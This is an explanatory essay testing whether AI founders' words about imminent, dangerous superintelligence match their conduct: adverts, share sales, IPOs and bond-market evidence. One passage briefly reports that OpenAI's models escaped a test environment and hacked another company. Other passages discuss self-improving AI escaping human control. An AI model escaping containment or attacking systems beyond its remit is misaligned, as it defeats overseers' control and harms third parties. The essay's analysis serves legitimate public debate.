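# Do AI founders believe what they say about takeoff? The argument from their behaviour

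## What have AI founders said about takeoff, and what would it mean for them to believe it?

The heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly said in public that their industry is close to building machines far more capable than any human. Several have added that such machines could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Meanwhile, they sell subscriptions, sign contracts for data centres and list their companies on the stock market, much as the heads of any fast-growing business would. Critics treat this conduct as evidence that the founders don't believe what they say, because someone who expected the world to change beyond recognition within a few years, perhaps fatally, would surely behave differently. Whether that inference works depends on exactly what the founders have claimed and what believing it would involve.

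Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. The company sells subscriptions and gets much of the rest of its money from private investors. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which sells its Claude models largely to businesses. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) dates Anthropic's stock market listing to 19 November 2026. Google DeepMind began as a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now funds it from its profits. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta funds its AI work mainly from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, started xAI in 2023 and has since folded it into SpaceX, his rocket company. Ilya Sutskever,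 another OpenAI co-founder, left to help start Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. SSI is funded by venture capital, and its founders said at the outset that their first product would be a safe superintelligence.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, but usage varies. *The Problem* (2024) describes the companies' stated goal as AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants the whole effort to stop. Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that works at human level in many fields. "Many fields" is a much lower bar than "anything", so one founder can say AGI is close while another says it is years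 off, even if they agree about the technology.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gives an unusually specific definition of his own term, "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, which may explain why his dates can look cautious next to other people's.

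Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Researchers use a model to write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner or is better, and that model then does a larger share of the work on its own successor. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman imagined the result as a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation speeds up research by more than the remaining obstacles slow it down. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complex.

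Self-improvement also comes in weak and strong forms. In the weak form, AI helps human researchers build better AI. In the strong form, a model builds its successor without human involvement. A founder who says that self-improvement "has started" nearly always means the weak form, but the frightening scenarios depend on the strong form or something close to it.

The founders also speak of "the singularity", a hypothetical point past which change is too fast for people to follow or control, though no measurable threshold defines it.

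### What the founders have said

AI founders make two claims that should be kept separate. The imminence claim is that superintelligence or takeoff is a few years away or has begun. The danger claim is that this technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People confuse them because the best-known speakers make both, but neither claim implies the other.

Altman's public statements about AI differ widely in how much danger they convey. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in 2025, though he added that the help existing tools gave researchers was only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", not the same as an AI rewriting its own code. He wrote serenely that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He did write that the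 industry had to solve the safety problems, and he put that ahead of spreading the technology widely. But a newcomer could not tell from the post that Altman had signed a public warning about human extinction two years earlier.

Altman went further in an interview released by the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, and he expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News noted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

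By the end of the year, the danger claim had returned. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that his confidence in starting "full RSI" without harm to people was "not super-high". Sanders also reports Altman's latest statement on timing, that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity".

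Altman said in June 2025 that we were past the event horizon, in July 2026 that we were inside the singularity, and in December 2026 that we were on its eve. The last statement puts us at an earlier stage than the first two. He probably didn't change his mind. More likely, he uses this language to convey a mood ("very soon, very big") rather than to make a forecast that anyone could check. That makes it hard to work out what he believes, because a claim with no fixed content is as hard to believe as it is to disprove.

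Amodei has been more specific. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". In the same essay, he estimated that AI was also perhaps one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. (Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power.) By September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry.

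Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. When he gave that range on a podcast in 2023, he was describing something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which covers more than extinction. Nolan reports that Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share the concern.

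The remaining founders spread out between these two.

- **Musk** makes both claims, and bluntly. Since 2024 he has repeatedly given a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of the next.
- **Legg** has for many years given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028.
- **Hassabis** was slower. In 2025 he still spoke of five to ten years, though he has since moved closer to the others.
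- **Zuckerberg** makes the imminence claim almost alone. In a letter of July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves. On danger he offered a sentence or two about "novel safety concerns".
- **Sutskever** leans the other way. He built a company around the danger, yet in late 2025 he put AI that learns as well as a human some five to twenty years off.

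The closest the founders have come to a shared position on the danger of AI is a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, which says the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever all signed it. Musk and Zuckerberg did not, though we can infer little from this about Musk, since he had already signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause.

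The claim that takeoff is imminent and the claim that it is dangerous call for different conduct. A founder who believes only the first has good reason to borrow heavily, buy every available chip and rush to market, because the rewards would be enormous and close. Spending on that scale is some evidence that the founder believes takeoff is imminent, but it is harder to reconcile with a belief that takeoff is dangerous. Anyone who argues that founders don't believe what they say therefore has to specify which claim.

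### Believing something at 20%

Belief in takeoff comes in degrees. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%, and a founder can sincerely report a credence in takeoff well below 50%.

Take a founder who gives a 50% chance of takeoff within three years and a 20% chance of catastrophe. To keep the sums simple, suppose that catastrophe can come only through such a takeoff. The founder's expectations then look like this:

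| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| No takeoff within three years | 50% |
| Takeoff, and it goes acceptably | 30% |
| Takeoff, and catastrophe | 20% |

The most likely single outcome is no takeoff, in which case the company still has salaries to pay and data centres to fill in year four. A founder with these numbers who neglected revenue would be relying on a forecast they think has an even chance of being wrong. So selling products isn't proof of bad faith. The 20% chance of catastrophe also reflects serious concern about the technology, since it implies a 40% chance if takeoff happens (20 divided by 50).

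Hedged belief doesn't excuse everything, though. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks extinction is 20% likely, and who can lower that figure even slightly, has a reason to act that outweighs nearly every ordinary business consideration. The test of a founder's sincerity is therefore what they do when they could lower the risk by sacrificing something, rather than whether their company has a sales department.

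Press coverage tends to strip the hedges out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported Amodei as writing that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. What Amodei wrote was that it could, alongside a warning that nothing in the essay was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Readers who meet only the flat version will find his later conduct more puzzling than it is. (The hedge is also convenient. A forecaster who disclaims even likelihood can never be wrong.)

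In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On his view, the risk depends on who builds the technology and how, and can become very small with the right choices. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to think nobody could build AI safely. His 10 to 25% estimate therefore already accounts for people like him trying to reduce the risk. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were also unwilling to rule out smarter-than-human AI within a year or two, and they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. They and Amodei are not far apart on timing, but they disagree about how likely disaster is once the machines exist and whether a careful builder improves the odds. A founder can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still keep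 building because they think a careful builder improves the odds, but it is fair to ask how they reached that conclusion.

### Four explanations

Suppose a founder says that superintelligence is near and might be catastrophic, and keeps running a company that is building it. This has at least four possible explanations.

The simplest is sincerity: the founder believes the words, at roughly the credence stated, and has reasons for acting as they do.

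The cynical reading is that founders predict takeoff because it pays, and privately expect something much tamer. In the same post in which he defined AGI, Altman told readers that money spent on AI buys "continuous and predictable gains", and that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. Someone raising capital would want investors to believe that forecast. Amodei (2024) acknowledged the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that AI companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book" (traders' slang for praising what you own).

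Motivated belief lies between the two. The founder is sincere, but holds the belief partly because it is useful. Someone whose status, fortune and sense of purpose all depend on AI being the most important technology in history will find the evidence for that persuasive. Private emails would not reveal the motive, because the founder holds the same view in private as in public. A pattern of opinions changing whenever the founder's interests changed would reveal it.

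The last possibility is idle belief, where the founder accepts the claim in the abstract and would defend it in an argument, but doesn't use it to make decisions. Many people similarly know that they will die but never write a will. An idle believer's private words match the public ones too, so the difference shows only in their choices, mostly those the belief should have changed.

These explanations can overlap, and a statement that helps a founder's business may still be honest. Kahn read Amodei's January essay as a marketing message as much as a prophecy, because Anthropic sells safety, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Different founders may also need different explanations. Altman, Amodei and Sutskever have all had to persuade outside investors that something enormous is coming, whereas Hassabis draws on Alphabet's profits and Zuckerberg on Meta's, so the first three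 have a stronger motive for salesmanship. Even one founder's claims may need different explanations, since someone who has staked a company on takeoff being imminent could be wholly sincere about that but believe only idly that it is dangerous.

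## What is the argument that they do not act as if they believed it?

Without its examples, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. The founders say that superintelligence is near and could be catastrophic.
2. Anyone who believed that would do certain things, such as halting development or ignoring small sources of revenue.
3. The founders do the opposite.
4. Therefore, the founders do not believe what they say.

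This is the inconsistency argument. Its conclusion follows if its premises are true. Most of the dispute is over premise 2, because the founders' conduct is largely public but what a believer would do in their place is guesswork.

Premise 2 also depends on what the founders want. A climber who thinks a mountain has a one in ten chance of killing her may climb it anyway, and nobody concludes that she thinks it is safe. The economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in *The Big Whine* that if Musk, Altman and Amodei really fear their own products, "there seems an obvious solution: shut the company down". He compared them to a fertiliser company that discovers its product could give millions of people cancer, announces this and keeps producing it by the truckload. But Baker also describes the three men as known for "immense greed", and the greedier they are, the less their conduct reveals about their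 beliefs, because a sufficiently greedy person would keep selling a product they thought might kill millions. Baker can infer disbelief from the founders' conduct only if they would care enough to stop if they believed their products were that dangerous.

### Adverts, share sales and departures

Baker's complaint is about danger. A different set of examples concerns timing, and the handiest collection of them comes from an opponent of the argument. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists fourteen things that "people will say", each beginning with the words of the title. OpenAI wouldn't be selling adverts in ChatGPT or taking referral fees on shopping. Its employees wouldn't be selling their shares to outside investors. Anthropic wouldn't have a dozen vacancies for software developers if it were about to automate software development. Sutskever,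 Mira Murati and John Schulman, all senior figures at OpenAI, wouldn't have left to create "underfunded" labs of their own. (These are paraphrases of a common attitude, and the essay attributes them to nobody in particular.)

Each example relies on an inference about what a believer would find worthwhile. Advertising income is trivial next to the wealth that a superintelligence could create, so a believer would have little reason to assign scarce engineers to it. An employee who sells shares today gives up whatever they will be worth after takeoff. And someone who thinks OpenAI is three years from superintelligence has little reason to leave and start again from nothing.

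The examples vary a lot in quality. Employees' share sales are evidence about employees, who may think their boss is exaggerating. The claim that President Trump wouldn't have allowed sales of advanced chips to China if superintelligence were near has no bearing on what any founder thinks. Sutskever's departure doesn't conflict with his public forecast, which is one of the slowest among the founders. The adverts are a better example, because Altman runs the company that sells them and says takeoff has begun. Whether the cost of computing explains them depends on how AI companies fund themselves.

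### June 2026

The best-known example comes from early June 2026. On 1 June Anthropic disclosed that it was moving towards a stock market listing. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged and argued that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). The same day, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". On 9 June Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.

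Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, wrote that "the tension is hard to miss." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype before its IPO. Tom's Hardware found it odd that a company would ask for a pause button while teaching its AI to build itself.

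The usual account gets some details wrong. Stan wrote that both companies had released their most powerful models in those two weeks, but OpenAI's next flagship appeared only on 26 June, in a limited preview described in the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI was also in less of a hurry to go public than its filing made it seem, since the company said at the time that a listing might "be a while". Altman told staff on 24 June that he was leaning towards a 2027 listing, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

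More importantly, neither company had called for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it, but the means of verification did not exist. Altman and Pachocki wanted an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown later. A company that says "we would stop if everyone else did" doesn't contradict itself by continuing while nobody else stops, although it has chosen a condition that it can be fairly sure nobody will meet soon. It is a separate argument whether competition leaves these companies no choice.

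The remaining charge is mostly against Anthropic. Within nine days it disclosed its plans for a stock market listing, warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, and released a more capable model. bne IntelliNews's *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) added that two months earlier the company had called an equivalent system too dangerous for general release. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the public version passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. That restriction addresses the worry about hackers, but not the worry in Anthropic's own paper that AI would speed up the building of AI.

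OpenAI has a similar problem. In the same post that discussed slowing down, Altman and Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three goals. The Decoder called the combination somewhat awkward. Altman and Pachocki's explanation was that making AI safe is itself a hard research problem, and people will need AI's help to solve it in time. This may well be right, but it is also the explanation one would expect from a company that wanted to build the automated researcher anyway.

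The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made the month's most precise criticism because, unlike most critics, he named an exact act that a believer could perform. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed that the lab with the best model should give everyone else access to it but promise not to use it for its own frontier research. He argued that if you say AI should slow down and you have the best model, "you should ensure your org ...". Anthropic had done the reverse. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, so he was asking only for consistency. He also claimed that under his proposal the frontier couldn't advance "by definition", but a rival could use the borrowed model to build a better one.

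### Near or dangerous?

The adverts are part of the argument that founders don't act as if takeoff is near, and the fertiliser company is part of the argument that they don't act as if it is dangerous. Critics often treat these as one argument, but the companies' heavy spending is consistent with believing that takeoff is near and fits poorly with believing that it is dangerous.

Masayoshi Son is a useful case because he predicts that superintelligence is close without warning that it might kill everyone. Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and told his shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. A former colleague describes him as evangelical about benign AI. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* asked in December 2025 whether Son and other moguls really believed that superintelligence was imminent, and reported that SoftBank had sold its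 entire $5.8 billion stake in the chipmaker Nvidia while finding the money for a $40 billion commitment to OpenAI. SoftBank gave up a large holding in one of the safest beneficiaries of the AI boom to concentrate on a company that loses money. This is about what you would expect from someone who thinks superintelligence is close and will be wonderful, though it would be alarming from someone who thought it might kill everyone.

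Other acts also point different ways, depending on which claim is at issue:

| Act | Belief that takeoff is near | Belief that takeoff is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Raising vast sums to build faster | Fits | Counts against |
| Releasing a more capable model | Fits | Counts against |
| Putting adverts in ChatGPT | Counts against, weakly | Says little |
| Selling shares early | Counts against | Says little |
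| Leaving a leading lab to start a small one | Counts against | Fits, if the new lab is more careful |

A critic who switches between saying that founders don't think AI is near and saying that they don't think it is dangerous can count any behaviour as evidence of disbelief, so the behaviour doesn't support the conclusion. If OpenAI raises $100 billion, the critic can say Altman doesn't think AI is dangerous. If it cuts back and sells adverts, the critic can say he doesn't think AI is near. The critic can also say that Sutskever left because he thought OpenAI was nowhere close to superintelligence, and that Altman stayed because he isn't worried about it.

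The same goes for stock market listings. In June critics cited OpenAI's filing as a sign of insincerity. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that by September Altman was calling a listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic went ahead with its own. Anyone who took the filing as evidence that Altman was insincere should take the retreat as at least weak evidence that he was sincere. Android Authority had already described a message in which he reportedly told staff that the timing of a listing depended partly on whether OpenAI's AI could create new AI by itself. If the report is accurate, his belief that takeoff was imminent was affecting at least one business decision.

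Altman, Amodei and Musk say both that the technology is dangerous and that it is close, so it is fair to ask whether their conduct fits both claims. Someone who thinks a dangerous technology is very close has more reason to want it slowed than someone who thinks it is a century away. But this is still the argument about danger, and a critic who makes it cannot use the adverts as evidence.

### A test for the evidence

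What matters about any act is how much more likely it is from one kind of founder than from the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability that a believer would do the thing, divided by the probability that a non-believer would. A rule of probability called Bayes' theorem then gives the effect on anyone's opinion:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The prior odds are the odds you gave before learning of the act, and the posterior odds are the odds you should give afterwards.

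Running adverts is evidence of disbelief, as critics say, but it may be weak evidence. If, purely for illustration, a founder who believes takeoff is near has a 70% chance of running adverts, because the company needs money in any case, and a founder who doesn't believe it has a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. A reader who started with a 50% probability that the founder believes it now has odds of 0.78, or a probability of about 44%, which is a drop of six percentage points. To bring the same reader down to 10%, the act would have to be nine times as likely from a non-believer as from a believer.

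A critic who counts running adverts as evidence against belief must also count not running them as evidence for it. With the same numbers, a believer has a 30% chance of not running adverts and a non-believer has a 10% chance. So if OpenAI had refused to sell them, the likelihood ratio would have been 3, and the reader should have raised the probability that OpenAI believes what it says from 50% to 75%.

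Critics may reply that the adverts are only one item on a long list. If five acts each had a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and were independent, together they would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 22%, which is a serious case. But adverts, shopping fees and a stock market listing are not independent, because they all follow from OpenAI's need for a great deal of money. A reader who already knows about that need learns much less from the fifth act than from the first.

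Rare acts are a different kind of evidence. Suppose a founder who sincerely feared AI had a 5% chance of adopting Howard's proposal and barring his own company from using its best model for frontier research, and a founder who didn't fear it had a 0.1% chance. Anthropic's failure to do so would then lower a reader's confidence that its founders fear AI only from 50% to about 49%, since hardly any founder of either kind would have done it. If a company did do it, the likelihood ratio would be 50, and the reader's confidence in its founders' fear should rise from 50% to 98%. The acts that could settle the question are therefore mostly ones that would hurt the company and that a cynical founder would have no reason to take, so they are worth looking hard for.

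Estimating these probabilities still takes judgement. A critic may think that only 10% of believers would run adverts, but that is a definite claim about how believers behave, and others can dispute it.

### From criti-hype to the autumn of 2026

The suspicion behind the argument predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a promoter's inflated claims at face value and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who warns that a gadget will control our minds has accepted the seller's claim that it can. Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists, and his charge doesn't depend on what founders believe. A Vice podcast later applied the idea to AI, describing doom as something people tell you about "when they're selling something".

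The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) shifted the argument to motives. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the politics of Prohibition, when Baptists wanted alcohol banned on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. He argued that some people who warn about AI are sincere, while others hope regulation will protect them from competitors. He also made the inconsistency argument, pointing to the gap between the words and actions of people who warn about AI while building it. By 2025 academics were making a similar charge. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), an AFP article, the German computer scientist Kristian Kersting imagined the companies saying "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it".

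The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon was accusing his former employers of recklessness, which is compatible with their believing what they say. Another Anthropic researcher replied that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) was unimpressed by both the companies and Coxon, and wanted stronger evidence of what Coxon had seen inside Anthropic.

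When Amodei, Altman and Musk then backed calls to slow AI down, critics responded quickly. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), though an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) called extinction a story that the industry had imposed, and *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) discussed the claim that fear sells. These objections are often bundled with the inconsistency argument, but most of them would hold even if the founders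 were sincere, since Amodei could fear extinction and still be relieved that reporters weren't asking about water use.

Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at nearly 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it listed. The warning is weak evidence of belief, because companies must disclose risks to investors and a cautious lawyer would mention extinction whether or not the chief executive feared it. The contrast with SpaceX is slightly more interesting, since Musk also warns of extinction but his company's risk section was much shorter.

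### If they don't believe it, is it false?

If the critics are right and the founders don't privately expect takeoff, they would have misled investors and governments, but AI would be just as dangerous. Other researchers' concern about that danger doesn't depend on whether Altman is sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

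Independent opinion has been more sceptical of the imminence claim. Barfield reported in March 2025 that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey is old for such a fast-moving field, and measurements of what models can do are now better evidence on timing. In June 2026 Anthropic cited results from METR, an outside evaluator, showing that the length of task AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. A reader can dispute how far to extrapolate that trend without judging Anthropic's motives.

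Despite his scorn, Baker grants that AI could conceivably cause human extinction, though he thinks a nuclear war started by Donald Trump is more likely. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the founders may have selfish reasons for their warnings but add that ignoring the danger could be catastrophic.

Even if the founders are sincere, that is little evidence that they are right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies pursuing them. So we should expect AI companies to be full of sincere believers, whether or not those believers are right.

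The founders' private opinions are still some evidence for outsiders, because founders see their companies' models months before the public does. If we learned that they expected progress to stall, we would have a real reason to doubt that takeoff is near. We would learn less about the danger, because nobody, even inside the companies, has yet seen how a superintelligence behaves.

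## Would a believer sell shares, run adverts and sign long contracts?

Critics point to OpenAI's adverts and shopping fees. Defenders reply that building superintelligence costs more than any founder has, that the investors who could pay for it want to see ordinary revenue, and that preparing for slower progress costs little. These replies are also guesses about what a believer would do, but we can check parts of them against bond prices, contracts and a long interview with Amodei.

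### Paying for the next model

Each generation of leading models needs far more computing power than the last. Matheus Popst's *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* estimates that the cost of building the best model rises tenfold every two years. By his rough figures, OpenAI raised about $40 billion in 2025 and was seeking about $100 billion in January 2026, though he warns that many of his claims lack sources. Popst expects that a company that paid for training out of its revenue would lose to a rival whose investors were willing to cover ever larger losses.

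Amodei described a similar constraint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said companies don't stop serving customers and use all their computers for training because without revenue "they couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals", and so they would have no new computers the following year. On this account, even a founder who was sure of reaching superintelligence would sell subscriptions to fund the work.

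The need for capital can also justify selling shares that the seller expects to multiply in value. Suppose the founders own all of a company, think it has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first, and expect it to be nearly worthless otherwise. They sell 10% of it and spend the money on computers, which raises the chance to 25%. Their remaining 90% is now worth as much, on average, as all of a company with a 22.5% chance, so they have gained from the sale. They would gain whenever the money raised the chance above 22.2% (20 ÷ 0.9). This threshold is the same however much the company would be worth if it succeeded, so expecting the shares to rise a hundredfold is no reason to refuse to sell.

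The adverts fit this account well. Altman told an audience at Harvard in 2024 that he saw adverts as a last resort, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI spends a lot on the computers that answer their questions, so adverts let it earn some income from them. A founder who expected no takeoff would run adverts for the same reason.

### What investors will pay for

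Popst argues that most investors treat AI as a normal technology and judge companies by their revenue, which lags far behind what the models can do. A founder might privately plan to have a superintelligence invent a hundred new medicines and then patent them. Investors wouldn't believe that, so he tells them he will take a cut of online shopping. Once he has promised them adverts, he has to deliver them a year later, or investors will doubt that he can run a company.

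If Popst is right, the adverts reflect what investors believe rather than what Altman believes. But a defender could explain any product this way, so the argument needs separate evidence that investors don't expect takeoff.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says the constant claim that AGI is close is central to the companies' sales pitch because it keeps investment flowing into computing infrastructure. If investors were paying for AGI, a company wouldn't need adverts to please them.

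One commenter on Popst's essay instead argued that superintelligence remains speculation, because trends in computing can stop, benchmarks are easy to game and AI's abilities are still uneven. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on what Altman believes or what his investors want from him.

### What the bond market expects

Government bonds offer a cleaner test of investors' expectations than shares in AI companies, which could rise because people expect healthy but ordinary profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, worked out what bonds should do if investors expected takeoff. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have no reason at all. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. A common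 textbook formula, with a term added for extinction, shows the size of the effect:

**r = ρ + γg + δ**

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as technology that pushes growth above 30% a year, which would raise the rate above 31%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would by itself add two percentage points. If investors thought takeoff was possible but not certain, the rate would fall between the ordinary 3% and these higher levels.

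Real rates are nowhere near that. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues argued that low long-term rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within the historical range and far below what the beliefs held in San Francisco would imply. He conceded that the method can only detect extreme scenarios. It would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2 or 3%, though 5% would itself be astonishing.

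News about AI doesn't seem to have caused the recent rise in interest rates, which might otherwise suggest that investors are starting to expect takeoff. Estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in these estimates during the three-day windows around major AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

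They took the idea of studying release dates partly from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). The July 2026 version of that paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around those dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The result passed the usual 5% test for significance over 15 trading days either side of a release, even after they corrected for the number of bonds they had examined, but it did not pass over 30 days.

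They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for AGI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, so investors do seem to respond to progress in AI. But Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields should rise when AGI seems closer. In a simple model, the fall means that investors lowered either their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 percentage points.

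Economists have offered other explanations for the fall in yields, since it would be odd for good news about AI to make people expect less growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In models of this kind, the gains can go mainly to people who own shares, while those whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to do worse. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that growth from AI would make US government debt safer, so investors accept a lower return. A single explanation may not be enough, because Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

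Maresca's model is a good reason not to treat low interest rates as proof that investors rule out takeoff. Still, the bond market shows little sign that investors are planning for 30% growth, which gives Popst's argument some support. A founder who needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to raise much of it from people who are preparing for a fairly ordinary future.

### Cheap insurance

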